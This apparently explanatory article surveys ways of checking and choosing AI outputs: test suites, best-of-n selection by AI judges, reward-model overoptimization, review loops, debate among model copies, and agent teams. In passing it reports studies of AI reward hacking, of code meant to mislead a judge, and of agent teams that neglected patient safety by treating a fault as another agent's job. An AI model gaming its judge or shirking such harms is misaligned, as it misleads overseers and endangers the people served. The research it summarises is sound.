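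A strict check can look more trustworthy than it is. Of the programs that passed test suites written by the largest Qwen model, 95.5% were correct, but this is partly because 63% of all the programs in the collection were correct. The suites accepted 42.2% of correct programs and 3.4% of wrong ones. If only 5% of the copies' programs were correct, then at those rates only about 40% of the accepted programs would be correct.

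Adding more tests may not help if they all rest on the same misunderstanding. *Verification Trap* (2026) increased the number of AI-written tests from 5 to 30 while choosing among the same 64 programs. When the tests shared a false premise, the system chose a wrong program over an available correct one almost as often with 30 tests as with 5 on HumanEval tasks, and only slightly less often on MBPP.

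### What raises the ceiling

Running more copies of the same model against the same check doesn't change any of the three numbers in the formula. But better tests, different checks and stronger models can change them, so an accuracy limit measured for one setup may not hold for another.

Better tests reduce *f*, and halving *f* doubles the odds that an accepted answer is correct. Stroebl and colleagues' extended tests caught mistakes that the original tests missed. Chen and colleagues improved AI-written tests in two ways, both of which need a solution already known to be correct. They first discarded every suite that rejected this solution. For the Qwen models, this cut false rejections from 58–81% to at most 5%, but only 20–39% of the suites survived. They then repaired the failed suites by running the known solution and replacing each wrong expected output with the solution's output. For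 one Qwen model, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%, and the surviving suites still caught about 95% of wrong programs.

A team rewriting an old program in a new language already has a known solution, since the old program shows what the new one should do. For new work, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, finding a correct solution may be the whole task. A few hand-checked examples are easier to get, but they rule out fewer bad tests.

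Evidence also supports using different kinds of checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 open models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. It measured the gain from a checker as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of a single attempt. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when the checker was another model in the same family, and largest when the checker was from a different family. The more similar the solver's and checker's answers were, the smaller the gain. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family.

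Lu and colleagues tested these predictions by letting small models retry up to ten times until another model accepted an answer. The measured improvements agreed well with the predictions. Gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Using models from different companies is better than adding more copies of one model, but some mistakes get past different judges too, such as the wrong MATH-500 answers that convinced six of eight judges.

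Stronger models help both by solving the task more often and by writing better checks. A higher *p* makes accepted answers more accurate even if the check stays the same, which is one reason the stronger models did better in the work of Stroebl and colleagues. In the data of Yin and colleagues, checks written by the older GPT-5.1 accepted 35% of valid attempts and 13% of invalid ones, while checks written by GPT-6 Astra accepted 67% and 5%. If those averages applied to a single task with *p* = 0.2, switching from GPT-5.1's checks to GPT-6 Astra's would raise the accuracy of accepted answers from about 41% to 76%. This is only a rough guide, because the averages include checks that reject everything and the invalid attempts were not a random sample of an agent's mistakes.

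AI can also help people find faults in existing tests, as it did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. Agents ran tests, read the code and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process flagged 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by software engineers flagged 249. OpenAI says that improving models have made faults in tests easier to find, but the AI-assisted review found fewer of the faults that lead to false acceptances. The largest difference between the reviews was in tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

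## Picking the best of several attempts with an AI judge

A test suite accepts or rejects each attempt separately, but choosing among several attempts only requires identifying the best one. In best-of-*n*, a system draws *n* attempts, an AI judge scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. No two attempts have to give the same answer, so the method works on essays, plans and programs, where voting does not. The scores don't have to be accurate in absolute terms, because a judge that is equally harsh on every attempt still ranks the same one first.

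The drawback of best-of-*n* is that it returns the highest-scoring attempt even when all *n* are wrong. A good accept-or-reject check would return nothing in that case.

### Kinds of judge

A reward model is a language model that developers have trained to score each response with a single number. They show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to score the preferred response higher. Developers usually use these scores as the reward when they train a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes best-of-*n* as using the same model to rank finished responses instead, which requires no further training of the chatbot.

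A prompted judge is an ordinary language model told to grade the attempts, for instance from 1 to 5. It can read a long record of an agent's work and needs no extra training, but it often gives two attempts the same score.

A judge can also compare attempts two at a time in a tournament. *GRACE* (2026), a system that answers questions about tables of data, requires the judge to list specific defects in both attempts before naming a winner. The loser drops out. A tournament of 20 attempts takes 19 comparisons, but a single bad decision can eliminate the best attempt. Comparing every pair is safer but takes 190 comparisons.

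Developers can also train a selector for one kind of work. *TRACE* (2026) did this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. Its selector chose among 16 attempts and averaged 78.6% accuracy on long searches, 3.1 percentage points more than a majority vote.

### How much selection can gain

A simple statistical model shows how the gain depends on the judge and on the number of attempts. Let *G* be the true quality of an attempt and *P* the judge's score, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are related in a straight line) with correlation ρ, then

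*G* = ρ*P* + √(1 − ρ²) *Z*,

where *Z* is the part of the quality that the score does not reflect. The system chooses by *P* alone, so *Z* averages zero for the chosen attempt, as it does for any other. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use this argument to prove that the expected gain over a single attempt is ρ times the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution. In standard deviations of true quality, the gains are:

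| Attempts | Perfect judge (ρ = 1) | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.62 |

For large *n*, the expected maximum grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln *n*). Even with a perfect judge, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds only about 0.7 standard deviations. A judge with ρ = 0.5 needs between 500 and 600 attempts to match what a perfect judge gets from ten. A better judge can therefore help far more than extra copies.

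To pick the best attempt, a judge needs scores that correlate with quality among attempts at the same task. A judge that could tell easy tasks from hard ones, but not good attempts from bad, would have a high correlation across a whole benchmark and be useless for selection.

Real scores rarely follow bell curves, so the model's predictions can be too high or too low. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, a simple trained judge chose among small computer-generated programs. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality, but with 4,096 attempts its picks reached only 32% of the quality of a perfect selector's picks. When AI models judged Python programs, the correlation was only about 0.12, yet with 32 attempts their picks reached 74%. The AI judges gave many programs the same few scores, which lowered the correlation even though good programs often scored highest. A version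 of the model that uses the order of the scores instead of their values predicted the AI judges' results with a typical error of 4%.

### When hard selection favours the judge's mistakes

In the ρ model, extra attempts help less and less but never do harm, whereas with real judges they can make the result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human opinions would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used them as judges. As *n* increased, the judge's score for the chosen response kept rising, but the response's true quality rose at first and later fell. They call this overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being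 a good measure once it becomes a target.

The true gain followed the formula

*d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*),

and α and β are positive numbers that depend on the judge. The distance *d* measures how far selection moves the output away from a typical response. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts, then tested it on up to 60,000. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Because *d* grows so slowly, the decline can take a very long time. By this formula, a judge that works best with 100 attempts would still do some good until *n* reached about 5 million. Larger judges had a smaller β, so their choices held up better under hard selection.

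Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes. If a judge's errors are random noise, picking the highest score partly selects for luck. This slows the gain, as a low ρ does, but does not reverse it. The reversal probably comes from responses unlike those in the judge's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge may keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long. Such responses are rare, but the highest-scoring of thousands of attempts may well be one of them.

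The decline can be much faster than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a small Llama model made up to 512 attempts at each problem, and a small open reward model chose among them. On the word problems of GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 attempts. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

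Their remedy is to mark down unusual attempts. They train a second network to predict the judge's internal representation of typical attempts, then subtract more from the judge's score the further off that prediction is. With this penalty, accuracy at 512 attempts was 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the judge and returning the attempt that the second network predicted most accurately worked better still, with 22.1% accuracy.

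Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain why a judge can help with a few attempts and do harm with many. On a task with right and wrong answers, best-of-*n* succeeds if the highest-scoring correct attempt beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that half of the attempts are correct and that their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of wrong attempts average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The top scores on each side then average:

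| Attempts | Best correct attempt | Best wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one of each) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

With few attempts, a correct one tends to get the top score because correct attempts score higher on average. As the number of attempts grows, the spread of scores matters more than the average, because the group with the wider spread produces more extreme scores. If correct attempts had the wider spread, more attempts would help in the long run even if their average score were lower. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four possibilities: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline.

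To see which pattern is common, Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score the 10,000 attempts per problem in the logs released with *Large Language Monkeys*, which cover 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct attempts had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong attempts often varied more, and the gap between the judge's choices and a perfect selector's often grew with *n*. Even when the judge's choices improve with every extra attempt, in theory their failure rate falls much more slowly than a perfect selector's. If scores follow bell curves, the judge's chance of failure shrinks as a power of *n*, whereas a perfect selector fails only when all *n* attempts are wrong, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially.

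Training the judge on more data also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let them choose among up to 8,192 responses. The best true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%. For the smallest judge, the plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well, which would mean faster growth.

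An AI judge can fall further short of a perfect selector as the number of attempts grows, even when no copy sets out to deceive it. In a study by Reddy M and Karmakar, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote at least 32 programs per problem, and a copy of the same model judged them without running them. On the MBPP programming tasks, the judge's choices achieved 84% of a perfect selector's quality when it chose between two programs and 73% when it chose among 32. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

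On 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, a set of 32 included at least one that the weaker judge scored 0.8 or higher out of 1 but that passed no more than a fifth of the tests. The researchers had not asked the model to write misleading programs. When they did ask for subtly wrong code, most of the code was correct, so that experiment provides little evidence about deliberate deception. But ordinary variation among honest attempts produced programs that the judge badly overrated, and choosing the program with the highest score will tend to select them.

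### Turning token probabilities into scores

Prompted judges have improved since then, partly because researchers have found better ways to read their scores. The most detailed results for agents come from Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Their judge reads the task and the full records of two attempts, then grades each on a scale with 20 levels. An ordinary judge would report the grade it considers most likely. Kwok and colleagues instead take the probability that the judge assigns to every grade and calculate the average:

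score = Σ (probability of grade × value of grade).

On a five-point scale, a judge might give one attempt a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. Both would normally get a 5, the most likely score. Their probability-weighted averages are 4.9 and 4.6, so the first attempt wins.

In one task, the agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. One attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results directly. The other stopped waiting, tested against a modified copy of the database, and failed the benchmark's hidden check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the pair 100 times. Its assessments mentioned the flawed test but described the difference as slight. With whole grades from 1 to 5, it gave a tie 88 times and favoured the correct attempt 12 times. Averaging the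 possible grades, weighted by the model's probability for each, removed the ties and put the correct attempt ahead in 69 runs, or in 77 with the 20-level scale. Settling the 88 ties by coin toss would have put it ahead in about 56.

The method also averages over three questions: whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of signs of failure. It repeats each evaluation several times.

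To choose among many attempts without comparing every pair, Kwok and colleagues run a tournament in stages:

1. They arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare each one with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second, which cancels any tendency of the judge to favour one position.
2. The few attempts with the best results become "pivots".
3. The judge compares every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
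4. The system returns the attempt with the best average result.

This concentrates the comparisons on attempts that have a real chance of winning. With *k* pivots, it takes at most *n* + *k*(*n* − *k*) + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons, so the number grows in proportion to *n* rather than to its square. In a test with 20 attempts at each of 89 tasks, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. The tournament reached 65.8% with one pivot and 67.1% with nine, while comparing every pair gave 67.4%. With one pivot, the tournament needed about a fifth as many comparisons as there are pairs.

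### How much of the selection gap it closes

The main experiments used stronger agents and fewer attempts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. For Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task. For SWE-bench Verified, three models each made one attempt per task.

| | Terminal-Bench V2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 83.1% | 76.1% |
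| Attempt chosen by the judge | 86.5% | 78.2% |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Share of the selection gap closed | 38% | 25% |

On Terminal-Bench, a perfect selector would score 9.0 points higher than choosing at random. The judge gains 3.4 of those points (38%), and on SWE-bench Verified it gains 2.1 of a possible 8.3. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the judge's gain there is three more tasks solved, and a perfect selector would have solved another five.

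On SWE-bench, the best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% by itself, so adding two more models and a judge gained only 1.4 points. OpenAI's audit also showed that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, so a judge can lose points for picking one.

On MedAgentBench, where agents look up patient records and medical guidelines in a simulated hospital system, the judge raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%, again with five attempts per task. The gain was much larger on AIME mathematics competition problems, where the method raised a model's accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0%.

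These agents were often limited by poor selection rather than poor attempts. Kwok and colleagues pooled all the attempts on Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard and found that for 98.9% of the tasks, at least one attempt had succeeded. A perfect judge could have nearly completed the benchmark by choosing among those attempts.

### Judging the same attempts again

A judge's score for the same attempt varies between evaluations, just as a copy's answers do, and averaging several evaluations reduces the variation. Kwok and colleagues measured the benefit on pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same Terminal-Bench task. The judge scored the successful attempt higher in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and 77.5% with sixteen.

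Sixteen evaluations removed only about a ninth of the judge's ranking errors. The rest recurred because the judge consistently overrated the same failed attempts or underrated the same successful ones. Averaging *K* evaluations divides the variance of the random error by *K* but does not reduce this bias. If every pair had the same independent 74.7% chance of being ranked correctly in each evaluation, a majority of fifteen evaluations would be right about 98% of the time.

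The ρ model shows where this leads. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of true quality, a bias that is the same every time it reads a given attempt, and fresh random noise, all independent and with a variance of 1. After *K* evaluations,

ρ = 1 / √(2 + 1/*K*).

This is 0.58 for one evaluation and 0.70 for sixteen, and it can never exceed 0.71, so more copies of the same judge would add almost nothing.

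Repeating the evaluation helps judges that give whole grades, partly because it breaks ties. Ties fell from 27% of comparisons with one evaluation to 5.5% with sixteen. Even so, sixteen evaluations by such a judge were only about as accurate as a single evaluation that used the probabilities.

Changing the judge helped more than repeating the evaluation. GPT-5.5's provider does not release its token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both attempts and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash for scoring. One such evaluation ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, better than sixteen evaluations by Gemini alone. Repeating the combined evaluation sixteen times raised this to 81.2%, so most of the remaining errors were again systematic.

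### When a judge has an advantage

Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older and cheaper model than GPT-5.5, but the attempts it picked as a judge were better than GPT-5.5's average attempt. This is possible because judging is often easier than doing the task. The judge sees the finished work, including commands that failed and tests the agent skipped, and it can compare two attempts that took different approaches. In the database task, the judge only had to notice that one agent had tested its query against the wrong database, not write a faster query itself.

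The advantage is smaller when judging an attempt is as hard as making one. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) studied judges that first answer the question themselves and then use that answer as a reference. These judges are most reliable on questions they can answer correctly. A judge that is confident in a wrong answer will mark down correct attempts. If the judge is another copy of the model that made the attempts, its own answer amounts to one more vote, usually for the model's most common answer, so it adds little on questions where voting fails.

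Copies of a model can also overlook the same mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a study of 14 open models in which, on average, 64.5% of a model's own errors remained after it checked its work. The models caught the same errors when the researchers presented them as coming from an outside source, so it may help to give the work to a fresh copy that does not treat it as its own.

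A fresh copy still has the same weights, however, and Lu and colleagues suggest that models, like people, tend to accept solutions that resemble their own reasoning. That would explain why judges from another model family helped the most in their tests. A judge from another company is less likely to accept an assumption the copies share. But if the answer depends on a fact that no model has learned and the record does not contain, any judge can only choose the attempt that sounds most plausible.

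## Copies that review other copies' work

Voting and AI judges only choose among existing attempts, whereas a reviewer can have work changed. Review can therefore lead to something better than any of the first drafts, but it can also make correct work wrong. Developers often organise copies like an office, with workers who produce the work, reviewers who comment on it or send it back, and a manager who divides up the tasks and decides when the result is good enough.

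### Repairs and corruptions

Suppose that a share *a* of the work is correct before review. The reviewer turns wrong work into correct work with probability *r*, the repair rate, and correct work into wrong work with probability *c*, the corruption rate. After one review, the share of correct work is

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

Review helps when the repairs, (1 − *a*)*r*, outnumber the corruptions, *ac*, which means that *a* must be below *r*/(*r* + *c*). If both rates stay the same from round to round, repeated reviews move the accuracy towards *r*/(*r* + *c*), wherever it started. Here are two reviewers that each repair 40% of wrong work:

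| Reviews | Accuracy, *c* = 5% | Accuracy, *c* = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 84% | 76% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 87.4% | 73.4% |
| Limit | 88.9% | 72.7% |

The reviewer in the last column makes the work worse overall on its first review, even though it repairs 40% of wrong pieces and spoils only 15% of correct ones. Out of 100 pieces, 80 are correct and 20 are wrong, so the review spoils 12 and repairs 8. A reviewer has to be more careful when more of the work is already correct. If 99% of the work is correct, a reviewer that repairs 40% of errors improves it only if it spoils fewer than about one correct piece in 250.

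Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derived this threshold for copies that revise their answers after reading one another's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, had already derived the same curve for a model that repeatedly reconsiders its own answer. They measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy in tests with eight models and eight sets of tasks. Changing the accuracy of the first answers did not change the final accuracy. If a perfect verifier protects correct answers, *c* is zero and accuracy climbs towards 100%, as it does when a system retries against a perfect check.

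In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without any new information. Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test.

In two of Zhang's results, the model repaired 35% of its wrong answers, but accuracy rose in one case and fell in the other. Llama-3.1-8B started with only 17% of the GSM8K word problems right. It spoiled 19% of its correct answers, but it had so many wrong ones to repair that its accuracy rose to 43%. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. It spoiled only 5% of its correct answers, but that was 159 answers and it repaired only 122, so its accuracy fell to 88%. By the formula, revision at these rates helps the first model only while its accuracy is below about 65%, and the second only below about 87%.

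The wording of the review request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, while pressing the models harder to change their answers made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. These models were reviewing their own work. A fresh copy may correct and spoil answers at different rates, but its review still raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

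### Managers who can send work back

Many systems let a manager reject a worker's output. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested whether this power improves business reports about gaming laptops. Two AI teams, each with a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, reported on the same 43 laptops. In one team the manager could send work back up to twice per report, and in the other it could only comment. For each laptop, both teams had the same data, the same worker instructions and the same model in each role.

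Five AI judges gave slightly higher marks to reports from teams whose manager could only comment than to reports from teams whose manager could reject work. The reports from the comment-only teams averaged 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.62, and were also a little clearer. The teams whose manager could reject work used 51.5% more tokens, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Their first drafts had been no different from the other teams', but when told to revise, the writer usually kept almost 90% of the text and added qualifications. In the 11 runs in which a manager who could reject work never sent anything back, the reports scored no worse than those from the comment-only teams.

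The differences are small, and the result for clarity depends on which judges are on the panel. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports disagreed about which team was better, and some of the added caution may have been justified. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should send work back only when it can verify that something is wrong. The experiment partly supports this, since the managers' opinions did not improve the analysis. But it could not test whether verification helps, because both teams got the laptops' specifications right in almost every report, leaving little to correct.

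A reviewer's rules for stepping in can matter as much as its skill. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, reviewed choices among seven policies. The right choice was the policy that best suited the whole group without breaking a limit that protected one person. The reviewer saw the same information as the proposer and could keep the proposal, replace it or escalate it.

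| Proposal under review (48 of each) | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Replaced none | Replaced all 48, always with a worse policy |
| Broke the limit | Brought 27 within the limit | Brought 47 within the limit |
| Within the limit but not the best | Changed none | Found the best policy in 30 cases, broke the limit in 5 |

Qwen never spoiled a correct proposal, but it missed many chances to help. Mistral repaired far more but spoiled every correct proposal. Neither model ever escalated. The wording of the request also affected the results. In an earlier version, which always asked for a recommendation, each model spoiled 85 of 96 correct proposals.

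Ali also tested an "evidence gate", a rule that lets a replacement take effect only if the reviewer records that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement does not, and a program confirms the record against the data. The gate protected all 48 correct proposals from Mistral. In the main experiments it blocked almost no repairs of broken limits, but it blocked all 30 of Mistral's other improvements.

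The better rule therefore depends on what the workers tend to get wrong. When Qwen made its own proposals, only 8 of 96 were correct. A second Qwen copy that could overrule them spoiled seven of those 8 and corrected two others, while with the gate it spoiled none and corrected one. With Mistral, the unrestricted reviewer corrected six and spoiled four, and the gated one corrected none and spoiled none.

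### Dividing the checks among reviewers

Another way to use more copies is to give each reviewer fewer things to look for. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) tested this on 300 computer-written credit memos that each had to meet six requirements. For example, every mention of the applicant's income had to agree with the figure in the employment section. In one setup, a single copy checked all six requirements, and in the other, three copies of the same model split them, checking two each. Liu also ran the single reviewer three times and counted a defect as found if any run flagged it.

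The first figure in each cell is the share of defects the reviewers caught, and the second is the share of correct items they wrongly flagged:

| Model | One reviewer | Three reviewers, two checks each | One reviewer run three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% / 16.0% | 73.3% / 25.4% | 85.4% / 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% / 4.7% | 83.4% / 7.6% | 95.6% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 2.5% | 92.9% / 2.9% |
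| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% / 0.0% | 99.1% / 1.3% | 100% / 0.1% |

Liu had predicted that dividing the work would help most with defects that came with a plausible explanation, such as an income figure that supposedly left out overtime. On the three models that missed some of these defects, dividing the work raised the share caught by 8 to 10 percentage points. But false alarms rose on all four models. With missed defects and false alarms weighted equally, overall accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, while token use more than doubled. On the two Claude models, running one reviewer on the whole task three times worked better than dividing the work.

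False alarms matter more when defects are rare. Liu put a defect in 37% of the items, far more than a real lender would see. If 2% of items had defects and Haiku's rates stayed the same, dividing 1,000 checks among three copies would catch about one more defect and raise about 12 more false alarms. A worker that acts on a false alarm may damage correct work.

Dividing the checks also deprived the reviewers of information they needed. A Sonnet copy checking income figures objected to a sentence that added a housing allowance, because that sentence fell under a requirement the copy had not seen. When Liu showed each copy the other requirements as background, Sonnet's false alarm rate fell from 1.3% to 0.3%.

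### Debate among copies

In a debate, several copies answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. A vote then determines the final answer. Debates often beat a single answer, but they use far more computation, so a fairer comparison is with a plain vote that uses the same amount.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debate 250 multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They got 56.7% right using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 independent answers got about 58% right using about 14,000. The difference in accuracy is too small to rule out a modest advantage for either method. But all five copies agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when answering independently. Debate can therefore remove the disagreement that would have warned a user of a mistake.

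Other recent comparisons give similar results. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), groups of copies were 77.35% accurate whether the copies read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone. Reading the others' reasoning corrected 107 group answers and made 107 correct ones wrong, and debate used 57% more tokens. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three copies debating for three rounds with a vote among nine independent answers. Debate did no better on any test and was 2.3 points worse on common-sense questions. Almost all of its benefit over a single copy came from the first exchange.

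Debate can also lower accuracy. On one set of difficult word problems in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a small model scored 24.7% with a single answer, 20.7% after debate, and 48.3% when each copy corrected its own answer alone.

### Effective team size

Copies that debate come to agree, and extra copies that always agree add no new information. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured how quickly this happens in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pull less hard on average as more of them pull together.

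They reuse the formula for the effective number of samples, but ρ now measures how strongly the copies' answers agree after they have revised them. A team of *N* copies has an effective size of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where ρ = *qN*^(−β),

and *q* and β are fitted to the data. If β is zero, agreement stays equally strong however large the team gets, and the effective size never exceeds 1/*q*. If β is between zero and one, agreement weakens in larger teams, so the effective size keeps growing but more slowly than the number of copies.

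For copies of Qwen2.5-7B that all read one another's answers, β was close to zero. The effective team size levelled off at about 1.2 on two multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on a set of mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, 30 copies that each reconsidered their answers without seeing the others' had an effective size of about 6. When debating teams mixed three families of models, their limits on the three tests rose to between about 1.8 and 2.9. Measurements on teams of up to five copies predicted the results for teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5 to 12%, depending on the model, so a developer can estimate the limit without running a large team.

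A team with a small effective size can still be accurate, because copies that all correct their mistakes also agree with one another. On the multiple-choice tests, the copies agreed almost completely before they exchanged any answers. On the mathematics problems, debate and solitary reconsideration both raised accuracy from about 10% to 26–28%, despite the large difference in effective size.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a placebo debate in which each copy saw other copies' answers to unrelated questions. On the mathematics problems, the effective team size was almost the same as when copies reconsidered alone. They conclude that the gains attributed to debate come mostly from reconsidering. Nearly all the models were small, but copies of the strongest ones agreed with each other even more. Five copies of a reasoning model that scored 87% by itself had an effective team size of 1.02 after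 debate.

### Responsibility for the whole

When a team of copies divides a project, a serious fault may lie outside every copy's part. People tend to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility". *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in teams of Claude models.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team in which a manager split the work among eight programmers. In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the scenario if the program missed it. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which to favour.

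The team's programs usually caught fewer cases than a single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share they caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and 5 points or less for two others. Assigning reviewers to the programmers, having the programmers review one another, or having the manager review everything did not reliably close the gap. Review did not reliably help even when the reviewers were told to test the safety of the whole system.

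To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program and notice that it missed patients. When team agents did notice, they were less likely to try to fix the problem, and some treated it as another agent's job. Across all five models, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. When the researchers compared runs that matched on whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the gap was 4 points. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the difference, although the analysis does not prove they caused it.

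The manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it, and wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for everyone. With both changes, the share of cases caught rose 32 percentage points, which brought every model's team back to about the level of a single agent. The safety lead alone added 26 points, though unevenly across models, and the document alone added 15. Agents did not test more often with the document, so it probably worked by making each programmer more cautious.

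On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the gap was smaller, at 3 to 17 points. The same two changes closed most of it, but differences in testing and fixing explained it less well. All the models came from Anthropic, and the results reflect how the agents weighed safety against cost as well as how often they made mistakes. Still, adding reviewers helped less than giving one agent responsibility for the whole result and the authority to change it.

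### Where review has helped

According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, communication between copies can raise accuracy when the copies hold different evidence, when something outside the team can verify their changes, or when the copies come from different models.

Extra evidence can help a reviewer even when it is a copy of the model that did the work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that reads every internal code change at OpenAI. The same model, Codex, writes code and reviews it. The reviewer does much better when it can look at the whole code base than when it sees only the changed lines. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive.

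A reviewer that sees only the changed lines cannot tell what the programmer forgot to change. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a small model that saw only the changed lines approved all nine incomplete changes. Even with the full record of the programming agent's work, one larger model caught only 17% of omissions. When GPT-4.1 received a structured summary of the evidence instead, it caught 91% of defects but rejected 86% of acceptable changes. A reviewer needs evidence that shows whether the particular change is acceptable, and more text may not contain it.

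Copies that hold different evidence also have to share it. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, five copies had to choose among four candidates. The facts they all knew favoured a wrong candidate, while the facts divided among them favoured the right one. After a debate they chose correctly 18% of the time, worse than guessing. The copies shared all the divided facts in only 6% of the debates. A single copy that had all the facts was right 92.5% of the time, so it is better to give one copy all the material whenever it fits in the context window.

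Different models can notice different mistakes. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and had AI systems look for them in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. The best system caught 71.6% of the errors with a single model. Six models together caught 83.3%, but combining their comments also adds up their false alarms, and users' main complaints about the system were already false alarms and minor quibbles.

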